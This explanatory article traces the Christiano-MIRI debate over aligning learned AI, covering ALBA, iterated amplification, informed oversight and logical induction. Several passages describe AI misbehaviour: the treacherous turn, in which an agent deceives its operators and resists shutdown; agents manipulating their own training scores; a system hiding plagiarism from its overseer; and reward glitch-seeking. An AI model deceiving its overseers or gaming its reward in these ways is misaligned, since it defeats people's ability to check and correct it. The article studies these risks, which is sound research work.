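# The disagreement between Paul Christiano and MIRI over aligning messy learned AI

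## The question and the people who disputed it

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence to pursue what people value, rather than unintended goals that arise while it is being built. From about 2014, the researcher Paul Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, disagreed about where to start. Christiano wanted to start from the AI that machine learning already produces, even though its makers do not understand how it reasons, and look for ways to direct it towards human values. MIRI's leading researchers doubted this could work for very capable systems. They thought people should first work out what good reasoning is and then build AI on that theory.

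The dispute ran mostly through blog posts, comment threads and private conversations, and much of it is hard for an outsider to follow. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, set out both sides in January 2017. She distinguished messy AI from principled AI. Messy AI comes from a search such as gradient descent, and its makers did not design its inner workings and do not understand them. Principled AI rests on an explicit theory of reasoning, so its makers can explain its behavior.

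### Learned systems and designed ones

Writing rules by hand for telling cats from dogs in photographs is hopeless, so engineers use machine learning. They set up a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and give the weights random values. Their software runs a photograph through the formula, compares the answer with the right one, and computes a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the answer was. It then uses calculus to find, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and moves every weight a little the other way. The software repeats this many thousands of times with more photographs. In this method, called gradient descent, each round replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η is a small step size.

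Training is a search through possible settings of the weights for one with a low loss. Engineers know exactly how the search ran, but they know far less about how the resulting formula tells a cat from a dog, because the method is spread across all the weights and no person wrote it. They have the same problem with brute-force search, in which a computer tries one program after another until one scores well.

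In reinforcement learning the system acts, for instance by making moves in a game, and a number called the reward takes the place of the right answer. Training shifts the weights towards whatever behaviour earned a high reward. The system's makers decide what earns reward, and that decision is their main chance to build in what they want. They can get it wrong, and even if they get it right, the system can do well in training and badly afterwards. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists several routes to unsafe behaviour in a new setting: the inputs change, an attacker supplies the worst possible prompt, the reward measured the wrong thing, or human oversight fails.

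Taylor's example of an algorithm whose reasoning people can follow is minimax, the standard procedure for two-player games such as chess. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth, and scores every position at the end. Then it works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. If move A leads to a score of 9 or 3, depending on the reply, and move B leads to a score of 6 or 5, minimax picks B. The complete reason is that B guarantees at least 5 and A only 3.

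It is also a reason a person could have had. Somebody who closely studied how people think while playing chess could in principle have arrived at minimax, and Taylor hoped that the same might hold for intelligence in general. She conceded to a reader that this depends heavily on the word "idealised", since people certainly do not play chess by minimax. The distinction is also less clear in real programs. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, combined an explicit search through moves with networks trained by gradient descent.

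### Christiano, MIRI and Taylor

Christiano had done mathematics with MIRI's researchers by 2013. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, he received a PhD in learning theory (the mathematics of what a program can learn from data) in 2017, then did alignment research at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center. He worried most about what he called prosaic AGI, meaning general AI at or above human level that people build without any new ideas about how intelligence works. By early 2016 he had a concrete proposal for aligning learned systems, ALBA ("algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization"), which MIRI (2016) shared with its readers that March.

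MIRI, which dates back to 2000, was a small organisation funded largely by donations. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* reports that 251 donors gave $589,248 in MIRI's 2016 fundraiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky was its best-known researcher, and Nate Soares was its executive director. It worked mainly on agent foundations, the study of idealised reasoning and decision-making. Dewey (2017), who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy but was speaking only for himself, set out his doubts about this research in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*.

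One root of the disagreement appears in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Yudkowsky said there that he had never had much hope of approaching an arbitrary AI project thirty years later and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project would need to have worked with a very high level of concern from the start. Christiano's programme would later try to take whatever AI technology works and find a way to align it with human values, which is close to what Yudkowsky had little hope for.

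Taylor stood between the two. She was the first author of MIRI's main attempt to deal with machine learning directly, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). The paper surveyed eight research areas around two obstacles: specifying the right objective for a learning system, and keeping the system from doing harm when the objective does not quite match what its designers intended. Taylor officially led the work on this agenda, but she wrote afterwards that it had gone slowly and that she had spent much of the time on other things. One of these, in November and December 2016, was the question of why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed.

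### Taylor's write-up

She posted the result on 29 January 2017, the same day as a companion piece on the motives behind MIRI's own research. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to both.

Taylor puts "MIRI" in quotation marks because people at the organisation held differing views. She uses "MIRI view" to mean some combination of the views of Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. She thought the three had quite similar outlooks, and that most people had them in mind when they spoke of MIRI's position.

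Her write-up lists eighteen intuitions. Both sides share four, six move people towards agent foundations, and eight move Christiano towards his own programme. She chose intuitions over research plans because she expected people to agree more easily on how compelling a single intuition is on its own than on which programme deserves the effort. An inefficient programme can also rest on a good intuition, so criticism of the programme may not refute the intuition. She acknowledged that prose conveys intuitions badly, and that a reader might find the words logical without feeling the intuition.

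The evidence that the list reflects what people believed varies by person. Soares confirmed to her that the agent foundations items were similar to some of his main intuitions. She mentions no such check for Christiano's eight items, though she thanks him for many conversations and he discussed the post with its readers at length. For Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, the only evidence is her judgement that they thought much as Soares did.

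The argument depends mostly on three definitions. A *learning problem* is a task on which people could score the AI's output with less than about two weeks of labour. Taylor admitted that the category looks a little weird. Its important feature is that checking the output takes fairly little labour, so training can use the check. Recognising objects in pictures easily qualifies. Later in 2017, in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Taylor gave philosophy as an example of a task that does not qualify. People can give feedback on philosophy, but the feedback does not fully explain how humans do philosophy, because whoever gives it already needs some way of thinking about the question.

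An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues some combination of different humans' values and does not significantly pursue other values that could affect the long-term future. This definition covers the system's aims but not its skill, so an aligned AI could still do great damage through incompetence. Christiano drew much the same distinction in the discussion under the post.

A system is *competitive* if it is nearly as efficient as any other AI, aligned or not, that people could build at the time. This matters because if the aligned version of a system costs ten times as much to run, somebody will probably build an unaligned version, and the aligned one may have little effect. The hard form of the question is whether people can make messy AI aligned and keep it competitive.

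### What both sides took for granted

Taylor lists four background premises that she thought Christiano and MIRI shared.

1. *Weak orthogonality.* It is possible to build a highly intelligent agent with a silly goal, and a mind that turns up in a blind search will have values far from human ones. A machine could be a superb engineer and pursue nothing except the number of paperclips in the world.
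2. *Instrumental convergence.* Advanced agents will by default gather resources and deceive their operators, because both help with almost any final goal. The paperclip machine makes more paperclips if it has more factories and nobody switches it off, so it has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop. Taylor uses the common name for this moment, the treacherous turn.
3. *Edge instantiation.* For most objectives that sound sensible, the highest possible score lies somewhere weird and bad. An AI that maximises the number of smiling faces might cover the landscape with tiny drawings of smiles.
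4. *Patch resistance.* A fix for one such failure usually leads to another. If the makers now rule that only living human faces count, the new maximum might involve facial muscles frozen in a grin.

Anyone who accepts all four will expect a powerful AI with carelessly chosen goals to be very dangerous, and will expect quick fixes to fail. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about the remedy, though they also differed somewhat in outlook. In a comment on the post, Christiano argued that an AI causes trouble only if it can outsmart people and also effectively optimises for inhuman goals. He saw several particular reasons to worry about powerful AI, but no general reason beyond them. He thought that if people could build a system to which none of those reasons applied, they could stop worrying about it.

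### Where the disagreement lies

The discussion cast doubt on the distinction between messy and principled AI. One commenter objected that what people can prove about an algorithm matters much more than which kind it is. Taylor agreed that the original question seemed like a false dichotomy by that point, and said it was not obvious where the actual disagreement was. She guessed that it was over whether people might succeed by developing aligned versions of the algorithms everybody else uses, such as deep learning, or by making their own. Either way, they need to end up with an argument for why the result is aligned.

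MIRI's view allowed for messy components inside an AI, as long as the designers severely restricted what those components could do. Christiano also wanted more than learning alone. In the comments under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, he wrote that he hoped for safe versions of each important ingredient of AI, which people could then safely combine, and he named search and planning as possible additions to ALBA.

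Wei Dai, a cryptographer and frequent critic of both programmes, instead saw two separate disagreements. One was about how much outside help humans need before they can work out what they really value. The other was about efficiency. Christiano was trying only to match unaligned AI built with the same mainstream techniques, while MIRI was trying to beat it. Dai was more pessimistic than either side on both counts. The second point fits Taylor's understanding that Soares thought success depends on an aligned project getting a substantial lead over the rest. Nobody settled which framing is right, and a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, still describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as messy and not yet precise.

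In January 2017, Taylor was still somewhat optimistic about Christiano's plan to turn arbitrary AI capabilities into aligned ones, and thought that even a failure would probably reveal a clear and important obstacle. She also hoped that the two research programmes would help each other. Agent foundations might find sound but impractically slow methods for discovering rules of reasoning that stay reliable when feedback is scarce, and something like ALBA might then turn those methods into a competitive aligned agent.

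Her later post that year, written when she no longer worked at MIRI, was less favorable. She wrote that ALBA had significantly improved her understanding of alignment but was "seriously incomplete", and that she did not know how to make much more theoretical progress on it. Christiano mostly accepted her description of his position. He expected to change course many more times and thought the approach would either succeed or teach him something substantial.

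## Christiano's case for aligning learned systems

In November 2016 Christiano argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He expected prosaic AGI, if built, to come from reinforcement learning, and nobody knew how to make reinforcement learning carry out human wishes. Engineers could only use it to maximise something easy to calculate, such as profit. He imagined a company run entirely by such a system. While the system is weak, laws and shareholders keep it in check, and people get cheaper widgets. A much stronger system could also influence government policy or manipulate its rivals, and shareholders could not readily make it represent their interests. People might agree to use only deliberately limited systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage. Christiano thought humanity would probably cope, but that the chance of disaster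 was far too high.

### Why start before the system exists

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over thirty years of AI research, learning algorithms had done surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of how to think. Work on aligning prosaic AGI could also be useful if AGI did need a new idea, since it would probably still use many of the same techniques. Prosaic AGI was also more likely if AGI came soon, which is when alignment research matters most. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it took longer.

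Christiano argued that waiting would help little, because prosaic AGI by definition involves no new ideas about intelligence to wait for. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might, with enough computing power and a lot of fiddling, become superhuman at reinforcement learning. Nobody could write comparable code for an alignment method, and not knowing the final network design wasn't the reason. Even if the right method depended entirely on some unknown detail, Christiano estimated that knowing that detail in advance would speed up the work by at most 1 divided by the probability of the most likely option. For example, if the most likely design has a 25% chance, researchers who bet on it will be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most four times as productive.

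Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that this is a claim about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. That makes it about as hard to establish as the claim that nobody can break into a given computer system, and he saw no argument for it that was nearly rigorous enough.

Christiano also wanted to find out whether prosaic AGI could be aligned. With strong evidence that it could not, people would know that they could not catch up on alignment after building it and would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. He thought AI researchers would probably need such evidence before they seriously considered building AI some other way. If alignment turned out to be easy, researchers should be able to solve it quickly and move on.

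### Alignment at sublinear cost

Christiano (2017) stated the general goal in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January of that year. Given any working AI, researchers should be able to use the same ingredients to build an "aligned analog" that is nearly as efficient and stays so as the ingredients improve. If nobody can do this, people face the legal and political problem of stopping developers from skimping on alignment. That problem is easier the closer researchers have come to the goal, so partial success still helps. A rule against skimping is easier to enforce if skimping saves 5% than if it saves 90%.

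Christiano hoped for sublinear overhead, meaning that the extra resources needed for alignment, as a share of the total, fall towards zero as the underlying AI gets stronger. For example, if the extra resources grew with the square root of the original amount, a system using 10,000 units would need another 100 (1%), and a system using 1,000,000 would need another 1,000 (0.1%).

Wei Dai thought this too optimistic. He argued that an aligned AI needs components that an unaligned one doesn't, such as a human controller or a process for working out complex human values. The added complexity makes it harder to design, maintain and defend against attackers, who would have much less to exploit in an AI that only maximizes paperclips. Dai also doubted that the search would produce a clear answer. He thought efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so researchers were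 unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody can build them. They would probably find only that building them takes much longer, for many untidy reasons.

Christiano answered that he did expect alignment to require extra work. He had first written that this work should be a fixed amount regardless of the original project's size, but when Dai pressed him, he called that too strong and said instead that it should grow sublinearly with the size of the project. To another commenter, who thought a steep trade-off was obvious, he conceded that alignment would add some overhead. He did not see why the overhead should obviously be around 100% rather than 1%, though he found both linear and sublinear overhead quite plausible.

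Dai then pointed out that researchers might know how to align technique A and technique B separately and still fail to align a system that combined them. Christiano planned to work through the most likely combinations one at a time and expected many of them to be manageable. He also said the most ambitious version of his goal might fail for a program that learns to predict how people will rate translations and then searches for the translation with the highest predicted rating. Neither of them could measure the overhead of alignment, since nobody had built an aligned analog to use for comparison.

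### How ALBA works

Christiano described ALBA on his blog in February 2016. It is a method for aligning AI built with one technique, model-free reinforcement learning, which does not use an explicit model of the world to plan ahead. ALBA takes the learning algorithm as given and supplies the reward function.

1. A human, called B0, scores some of the actions of a learning system. Training on these scores produces an agent, A1, which is less capable than B0 but much faster and cheaper to run.
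2. A1 then runs for many steps, with an external memory for its intermediate results and copies of itself to consult. This is amplification. The whole arrangement, B1, is slow, but it should make better decisions than A1 can make in one go.
3. B1 scores the actions of a new learning system. Training turns those slow judgements into a fast agent, A2, which is more capable than A1. This is distillation.
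4. A2 runs for many steps and becomes B2, B2 trains A3, and so on.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe. A1 may be very bad at answering it directly but able to split it into smaller questions about loads, materials and foundations. Copies of A1 split those further until each piece is easy, and then combine the answers. In a version Christiano described in early 2017, a person takes part in every round, and might have an hour to think and thousands of chances to consult the current agent.

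Each A learns to earn a high score for its next action rather than to accumulate reward over the long run. Foresight has to come from the overseer, which scores an action highly if it expects the action to have good consequences.

Overseers are slow, so the scheme is practical only if they check a small fraction of what the agents do. Suppose a reviewer spends 8 hours (28,800 seconds) on a decision that the agent made in one second. If the reviewer checks one decision in 28,800, review takes as much time as acting. If the reviewer checks one in 288,000, review adds 10% to the time spent acting. The agent must then learn to behave well everywhere from very few scores.

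Researchers knew of one clean demonstration that this can work, a method called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. Taylor and colleagues explain that a KWIK learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit everything it has seen, and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it asks a human. Suppose every Soviet tank in its training photographs stands in sunshine and every American tank under cloud. "Soviet means a certain shape" and "Soviet means bright" both fit those photographs, but they disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the learner asks. It asks only a limited number of times and, under certain conditions, makes no critical errors. But the guarantee requires that one of its hypotheses is correct, and efficient versions existed only for sets of hypotheses much simpler than neural networks.

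Christiano gave 20% as an example of acceptable overhead. Slower training accounted for 10%. The other 10% came from an overseer that needs 1,000 times as many resources as the agent but is consulted only once in every 10,000 runs during training. Training a whole series of agents could add much more overhead, unless the early ones need few resources. If each agent takes a fifth as long to train as the next, all the earlier agents together add 25% to the last one's training time.

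### The two lemmas

The argument that the agents stay aligned rests on two lemmas, which Christiano stated informally and did not prove.

- *Bootstrapping lemma.* If an agent A is aligned, the slower system B that comes from amplifying it is aligned too, and is more capable than A.
- *Oversight lemma.* If an overseer B is aligned and more capable than the agent it trains, that agent will be aligned.

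The argument combines the two lemmas by induction. The human B0 is assumed to be aligned. The oversight lemma then implies that A1 is aligned, the bootstrapping lemma implies that B1 is, and the oversight lemma implies that A2 is. Repeating these two steps extends the result to any later agent.

Christiano had a similar argument for competitiveness. It assumes that for every level of ability short of the maximum, some agent below that level rises above it when amplified. If the series of agents stalled at some level, amplification would eventually produce an overseer above that level, and the overseer could train an agent above it too. Only the limits of the learning algorithm would stop this, so the final agent should be as capable as the algorithm allows. He admitted that "capability" is a much less tidy quantity than the argument assumes.

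The induction has a gap if the agents are only aligned with high probability. Suppose A1 errs on one input in a million, each amplification makes 100 calls to the agent, and a single bad call spoils the result. B1 can then err on 1 input in 10,000. If A2 copies B1 faithfully, B2 can err on 1 in 100. In the next round, at least one of the 100 calls goes wrong about 63% of the time if the errors are independent, and in the round after that the system nearly always fails. Christiano saw that error rates could grow exponentially, so he required amplification to produce a system more reliable than its parts. Having several copies of the agent vote on each question would help with random errors, but copies of one agent tend to fail on the same questions.

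Training also covers only some situations. A critic of ALBA imagined a reward function that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary life. Every agent in the series could agree with its overseer until one became powerful enough to push the world into a state nobody had considered, where the same function would reward something terrible. Christiano replied that by "aligned" he meant trying its best to do what people want, and that an agent pursuing such a plan, knowing people would object, would not be doing that. He accepted that a learned system might generalise catastrophically, but saw this as a general problem of making machine learning robust, which researchers could study separately. In March 2017 he called it the largest technical uncertainty in his approach.

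### What an overseer can miss

Christiano himself pointed out the weak spot in the oversight lemma, which is that A may notice something its overseer B misses. Although B is more capable overall, some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels. It may be much less intelligent than its human reviewer and still be able to copy an obscure book, changing the wording enough to defeat a text search. The reviewer would spot the copying at once with both books side by side, but does not know which book to compare it with.

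Taylor's *Informed oversight* (2016), posted under the name jessicat, states the condition formally. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y to the overseer B, and B(y) the score B gives it. Training pushes A to maximise B(y), which amounts to maximising U(y) only if A cannot predict where B(y) is wrong. A may be able to predict these errors if it uses a consideration that B misses when choosing y. For example, suppose A solves a Sudoku puzzle and outputs only part of the solution. B can solve the puzzle too, perhaps in a different way, but cannot easily tell whether A's part belongs to any full solution.

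B could look at A's reasoning as well as its output, but it would need to understand how A works, and nobody understands how messy AI works. Christiano suggested training A to submit a report with each action. A system that writes novels, for example, would list the books it had drawn on, and training would reward an informative list even when the list exposed plagiarism and lowered the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues doubted that anyone could say in advance what such reports should contain, because the overseer also needs to learn about kinds of misbehaviour it has never thought of.

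The gap affects competitiveness too. If A can foresee that an action will turn out well and the overseer cannot, the action earns no reward, so A's better understanding goes unused. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a related danger in plans to hand alignment research to AI agents. Optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

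In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Taylor later objected that nobody could yet analyse the main parts of ALBA formally. To prove that amplification works, researchers would need a mathematical model of a human as a reasoner with limited computing power, and no existing model was adequate. The case for ALBA therefore rested on its parts being plausible, and she found plausibility hard to turn into research. Christiano thought researchers could avoid modelling human reasoning in such detail. He wanted an argument based on plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each.

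In the comments on the same post, Dai asked how anyone could be confident that a machine's long deliberation would reach the same conclusions as careful human thought. Christiano replied that an aligned AI does not need to share the values people would reach after long reflection, as long as it is competent and helps them stay in control while they reflect. Dai was not convinced, and raised a problem with building long deliberation out of short pieces. People who hear an argument or learn a subject change in ways they cannot put into words, so a system that every ten minutes discards whatever it cannot write down may never reproduce what one person could work out over a year.

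### From ALBA to iterated amplification

By March 2017 Christiano regarded ALBA as just one implementation of a more important general strategy, which was to distil a slow aligned overseer into a fast agent, amplify the agent into a better overseer, and repeat. He put the chance that this strategy would eventually produce aligned agents as good as the best model-free reinforcement learning agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". He had also stopped prioritising the conceptual problems and was working on a practical implementation, because he thought experiments would now be more informative.

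The scheme looked more like ordinary machine learning when a single agent, instead of a series of separate agents, kept learning while helping to score its own training. This saves a lot of computation, but the agent could manipulate its scores, and the manipulated scores could then reward further manipulation. To address this, Christiano suggested consulting an older copy of the agent, or having the human sometimes judge without the agent's help.

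The general strategy came to be known as iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification. MIRI (2018) published a critical summary that cited "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" as descriptions of the same approach. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* defines it as a procedure that takes an overseer and tries to produce an agent that does what the overseer would want, using a reasonable amount of training. It can achieve at most what the overseer could do by delegating to copies of itself, which could delegate to further copies. By 2020 the idea was well established even at MIRI, where Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, counted it among the major contenders.

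### Dewey's argument for learning from humans

In 2017 Daniel Dewey made a broader case that did not depend on ALBA. He thought there was about a 75% chance that what he called "learning to reason from humans" was more promising than MIRI's highly reliable agent design. He relied heavily on Christiano's writing but did not claim to represent Christiano's whole approach.

Most machine learning rewards good results and lets the system find its own way of reaching them. Dewey proposed training the reasoning itself, so that each step matches what people do or approve of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. Edge instantiation becomes less of a worry, since the system will not search for bizarre ways to score highly unless people would approve of that search. The system could also learn the rules of thumb and sanity checks that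 help people act sensibly before they have settled on the correct theory of decision-making. Dewey also wanted it to recognise unfamiliar situations, and to consult people and act more cautiously in them.

Christiano's approach does not require an AI to copy human judgement perfectly. Dewey quoted his argument that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. Christiano pictured the right interpretation of human preferences as a point surrounded by a massive crater of "good enough" behaviours. An AI anywhere in the crater would do things like ask its users what they want and avoid manipulating them, and in time this would lead it to the right interpretation. "We just need to land in the crater," he wrote. The argument is most persuasive for a system that is already trying to follow human preferences but has some of the details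 wrong, and less so for one that has learned to look obedient. Christiano acknowledged that outcomes could be bad if the builders get the underlying framework wrong.

Dewey also thought the approach would cope better with unforeseen problems, because researchers would not have to notice and formally solve every important question about reasoning before building anything. If they needed a deeper theory, some early systems would probably fail in ways that revealed it. He was fairly sure that such failures would not reveal every problem, since a treacherous turn gives no early warning.

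He gave three reasons for not going above 75%. Learned rules of reasoning might make it much harder to build an aligned system far more powerful than a human, and very little research had tested this. Parts of MIRI's programme might prove necessary after all, such as its theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove. He also called his own arguments "pretty loose", and expected to have missed something because so little work had been done in the area.

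## MIRI's case for understanding reasoning first

Dewey doubted that MIRI's theory would be necessary. But Soares and Yudkowsky, as he understood them in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, thought an advanced AI would very probably cause catastrophic harm unless people first made significant progress on many of the problems in agent foundations. They accepted that some other approach might make this work unnecessary, but they didn't know of one.

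### Putting confusion in a box

Taylor traced the case back to a method for handling confusing questions that she called cognitive reduction. People look for the algorithm that would make a mind feel confused about the question, instead of debating the question itself. Her example was free will, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett treats it. People feel that they could have chosen differently, even though their brains follow the laws of physics. One explanation is that a mind has to treat several actions as possible while it compares them, and this feels like freedom from the inside. Someone who accepts this explanation has much less left to debate about free will.

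MIRI's researchers hoped to find simple principles behind intelligence too. A subject can look messy just because nobody has found its principles yet. Taylor added that most people who study a confusing subject never look for the algorithm, and instead treat what confuses them as a black box. On this view, AI researchers do this routinely. Suppose engineers train a neural network to guess which mathematical statements are true. It may guess well, but the engineers still don't know what makes a guess reasonable, because whatever the network has learned about that is somewhere in its weights.

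### Logical uncertainty

MIRI studied this kind of guessing under the name of logical uncertainty. For example, the definition of π determines its 10^100th decimal digit, but nobody has calculated that digit, and a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The axioms of arithmetic imply the value of every digit of π, so anyone who gives the axioms a probability of 1 must also give the correct digit a probability of 1 and every other digit 0.

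*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Probability theory can model someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not someone who has the full blueprint and can't work out where the ball will go. Nearly everyone who predicts the results of a plan or a piece of software is in the second position. No satisfactory theory of this kind of uncertainty existed when MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper on the problem.

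One difficulty is that the reasoner has to consider impossible outcomes, such as the contraption dropping the ball into the wrong chute. Soares and Fallenstein suggested that it could keep each assignment of "true" and "false" to statements until it finds a contradiction. This doesn't settle how probable each assignment should be at the start. One team had defined starting probabilities with attractive properties, but two other researchers then proved that no program can even approximate them.

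MIRI published its main result on the problem, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues), in September 2016. The paper presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the output of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities, and refines these probabilities over time. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Roughly, the prices are reasonable if no trader with a limited sum to risk and a strategy that is fast enough to compute can make unlimited profits from them.

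MIRI wanted this kind of answer, a definition of good guessing rather than a method for training a system to guess. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and the result doesn't show what a trained network is doing.

### Why good test results are not enough

MIRI wanted such definitions because its researchers did not think tests alone could justify trusting a very capable system. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the best ones, searched for a circuit that produces a regular signal. It found one that used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this trick, and a system cleverer than its makers could find many more.

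Soares and Fallenstein therefore asked for an exact statement of the problem that a system should solve, and an explanation of why the system solves it. People could start work on the statement straight away, though the explanation had to wait until the system existed. Their example was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because a position does not dictate the next move as one step of a calculation dictates the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can search the whole tree, but programmers who know about it can say what their shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable description for intelligence in general.

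Taylor's example of minimax shows what people would gain from understanding how an AI reasons. If an AI always acted for reasons that a person could also have had, people could ask what they would do in its place, for instance if they were assisting a species of aliens, and expect the AI to do much the same. People who don't understand how their AI reasons would need a very different argument, which on this view is hard to imagine. In an essay on its approach, MIRI traced much of the risk from superintelligent machines to the possibility that people will build systems they do not fully understand.

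The problem is worst for questions on which nobody can check the answer. Astronomers draw sound conclusions about distant galaxies using rules of reasoning that work closer to Earth, and an AI could presumably acquire such rules too. Engineers might search through short programs for one that does well on many small tasks, then use it on large ones. Taylor described a short program that could make this approach go wrong. It simulates a universe, waits until something in it starts to use a certain terminal, and passes the engineers' data to that user. The user is probably a member of a civilisation that evolved in the simulation, with good rules of reasoning and values of its own. If the user worked out what its answers were for, it could do well on the small tasks and pursue its own ends later.

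The example is far-fetched as engineering, but it shows how a search for good performance can select a reasoner whose goals nobody chose. Christiano mostly agreed with Taylor about this and had written about a similar problem. He favoured theoretical work on it, although he would have approached it differently from MIRI.

In a companion piece, Taylor argues more generally that the first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of events will be good at planning. By default, the argument goes, this planning will happen inside learned parts that the makers do not understand, and it will probably be directed at a more or less arbitrary goal. Soares added that he was not claiming people must understand good reasoning before they can build a powerful AI, and that he would be less worried if he believed this. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led to the piece, was most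 sceptical of the first step. He thought the earliest systems of such power might plan only within certain domains, as AlphaGo does, without modelling consequences in the physical world.

MIRI's researchers also set out an agenda on learning systems in 2016. Two of its eight topics, informed oversight and the imitation of humans, were close to Christiano's work. Taylor and colleagues considered both this agenda and the one on agent foundations valuable. They warned that a more capable learner can be worse at the task people have in mind. For example, a system rewarded for its score in a video game may find a glitch that yields points and stop playing the game as its makers intended.

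### Dewey's doubts

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for MIRI's research, but settled for a simple one. They argued that people who don't know what they are doing will make many mistakes, and that even a minor mistake with advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. Dewey agreed that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no convincing description of what it was doing. But he doubted that MIRI's research would provide that description.

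He put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and favours the simpler ones. Two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired them, but it did not seem to have been useful for real systems. MIRI's theory might also require too much computing power, and approximations to it might lose the properties that made it attractive. Someone could perhaps describe a neural network as an approximation to ideal prediction, but that might not help anyone understand how the network works or fails.

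Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers about five of MIRI's papers, and concluded that this research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. MIRI's unfamiliar style may have put some reviewers off, but Dewey found their summaries thoughtful and mostly accurate. Still, he knew that good research can lack expert support, because he was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, and few professional philosophers had taken it up.

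Because of these concerns, Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because other research, especially on learning from humans, might leave the theory with little to add. These were rough judgements, and he expected some of what he had written to turn out wrong. A 10% chance was still enough to make him want to support some of the work, especially since few others were likely to fund it.

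Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, later pointed out that people had defended this research for different reasons. Some hoped only to become less confused, much as physicists had to understand motion before anyone could plan a flight to the Moon. Others wanted a theory precise enough to build at least one aligned AI from the ground up. A more ambitious goal is a theory that predicts the behaviour of any AI, including one built by methods that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for that, but thought critics such as Dewey might have had it in mind. Dewey's point about neural networks is strong against a theory of every AI but weaker against a plan to build one AI on new principles, although that AI would have to keep up with neural networks.

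### Soares's reply

Soares called Dewey's summary decent but changed the claim about minor mistakes. He meant choices that look small early in the design but later make a system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the early 1970s decision to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special null character instead of storing the length at the start. A program that copies text without checking its length can write past the end of the available space, which attackers can use to take over a computer. The decision was still a major source of security holes decades later.

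He did not think AI software had to be bug-free or proven safe. He thought a system with a serious design flaw would most likely not work. It might also be so obviously misaligned that its makers would know not to use it, but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time. This is much less alarming than Dewey's version of the case.

MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any AI that reasons realistically about the world has to cope with it, and Soares expected designers who understood such reasoning to direct it better. He did not think that each research topic guards against one particular failure. This confused one reader, since Soares had also said that MIRI often focused on failures it could foresee. Soares explained that MIRI did foresee several, such as an AI that misleads its programmers, and expected a better general understanding to help with many of them at once.

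He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to cite Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose theories engineers rely on. Their record is a good argument for basic theory, but it does little to show which theory to work on. Taylor acknowledged in her companion piece that the focus on problems such as decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

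### Aligned parts and the whole

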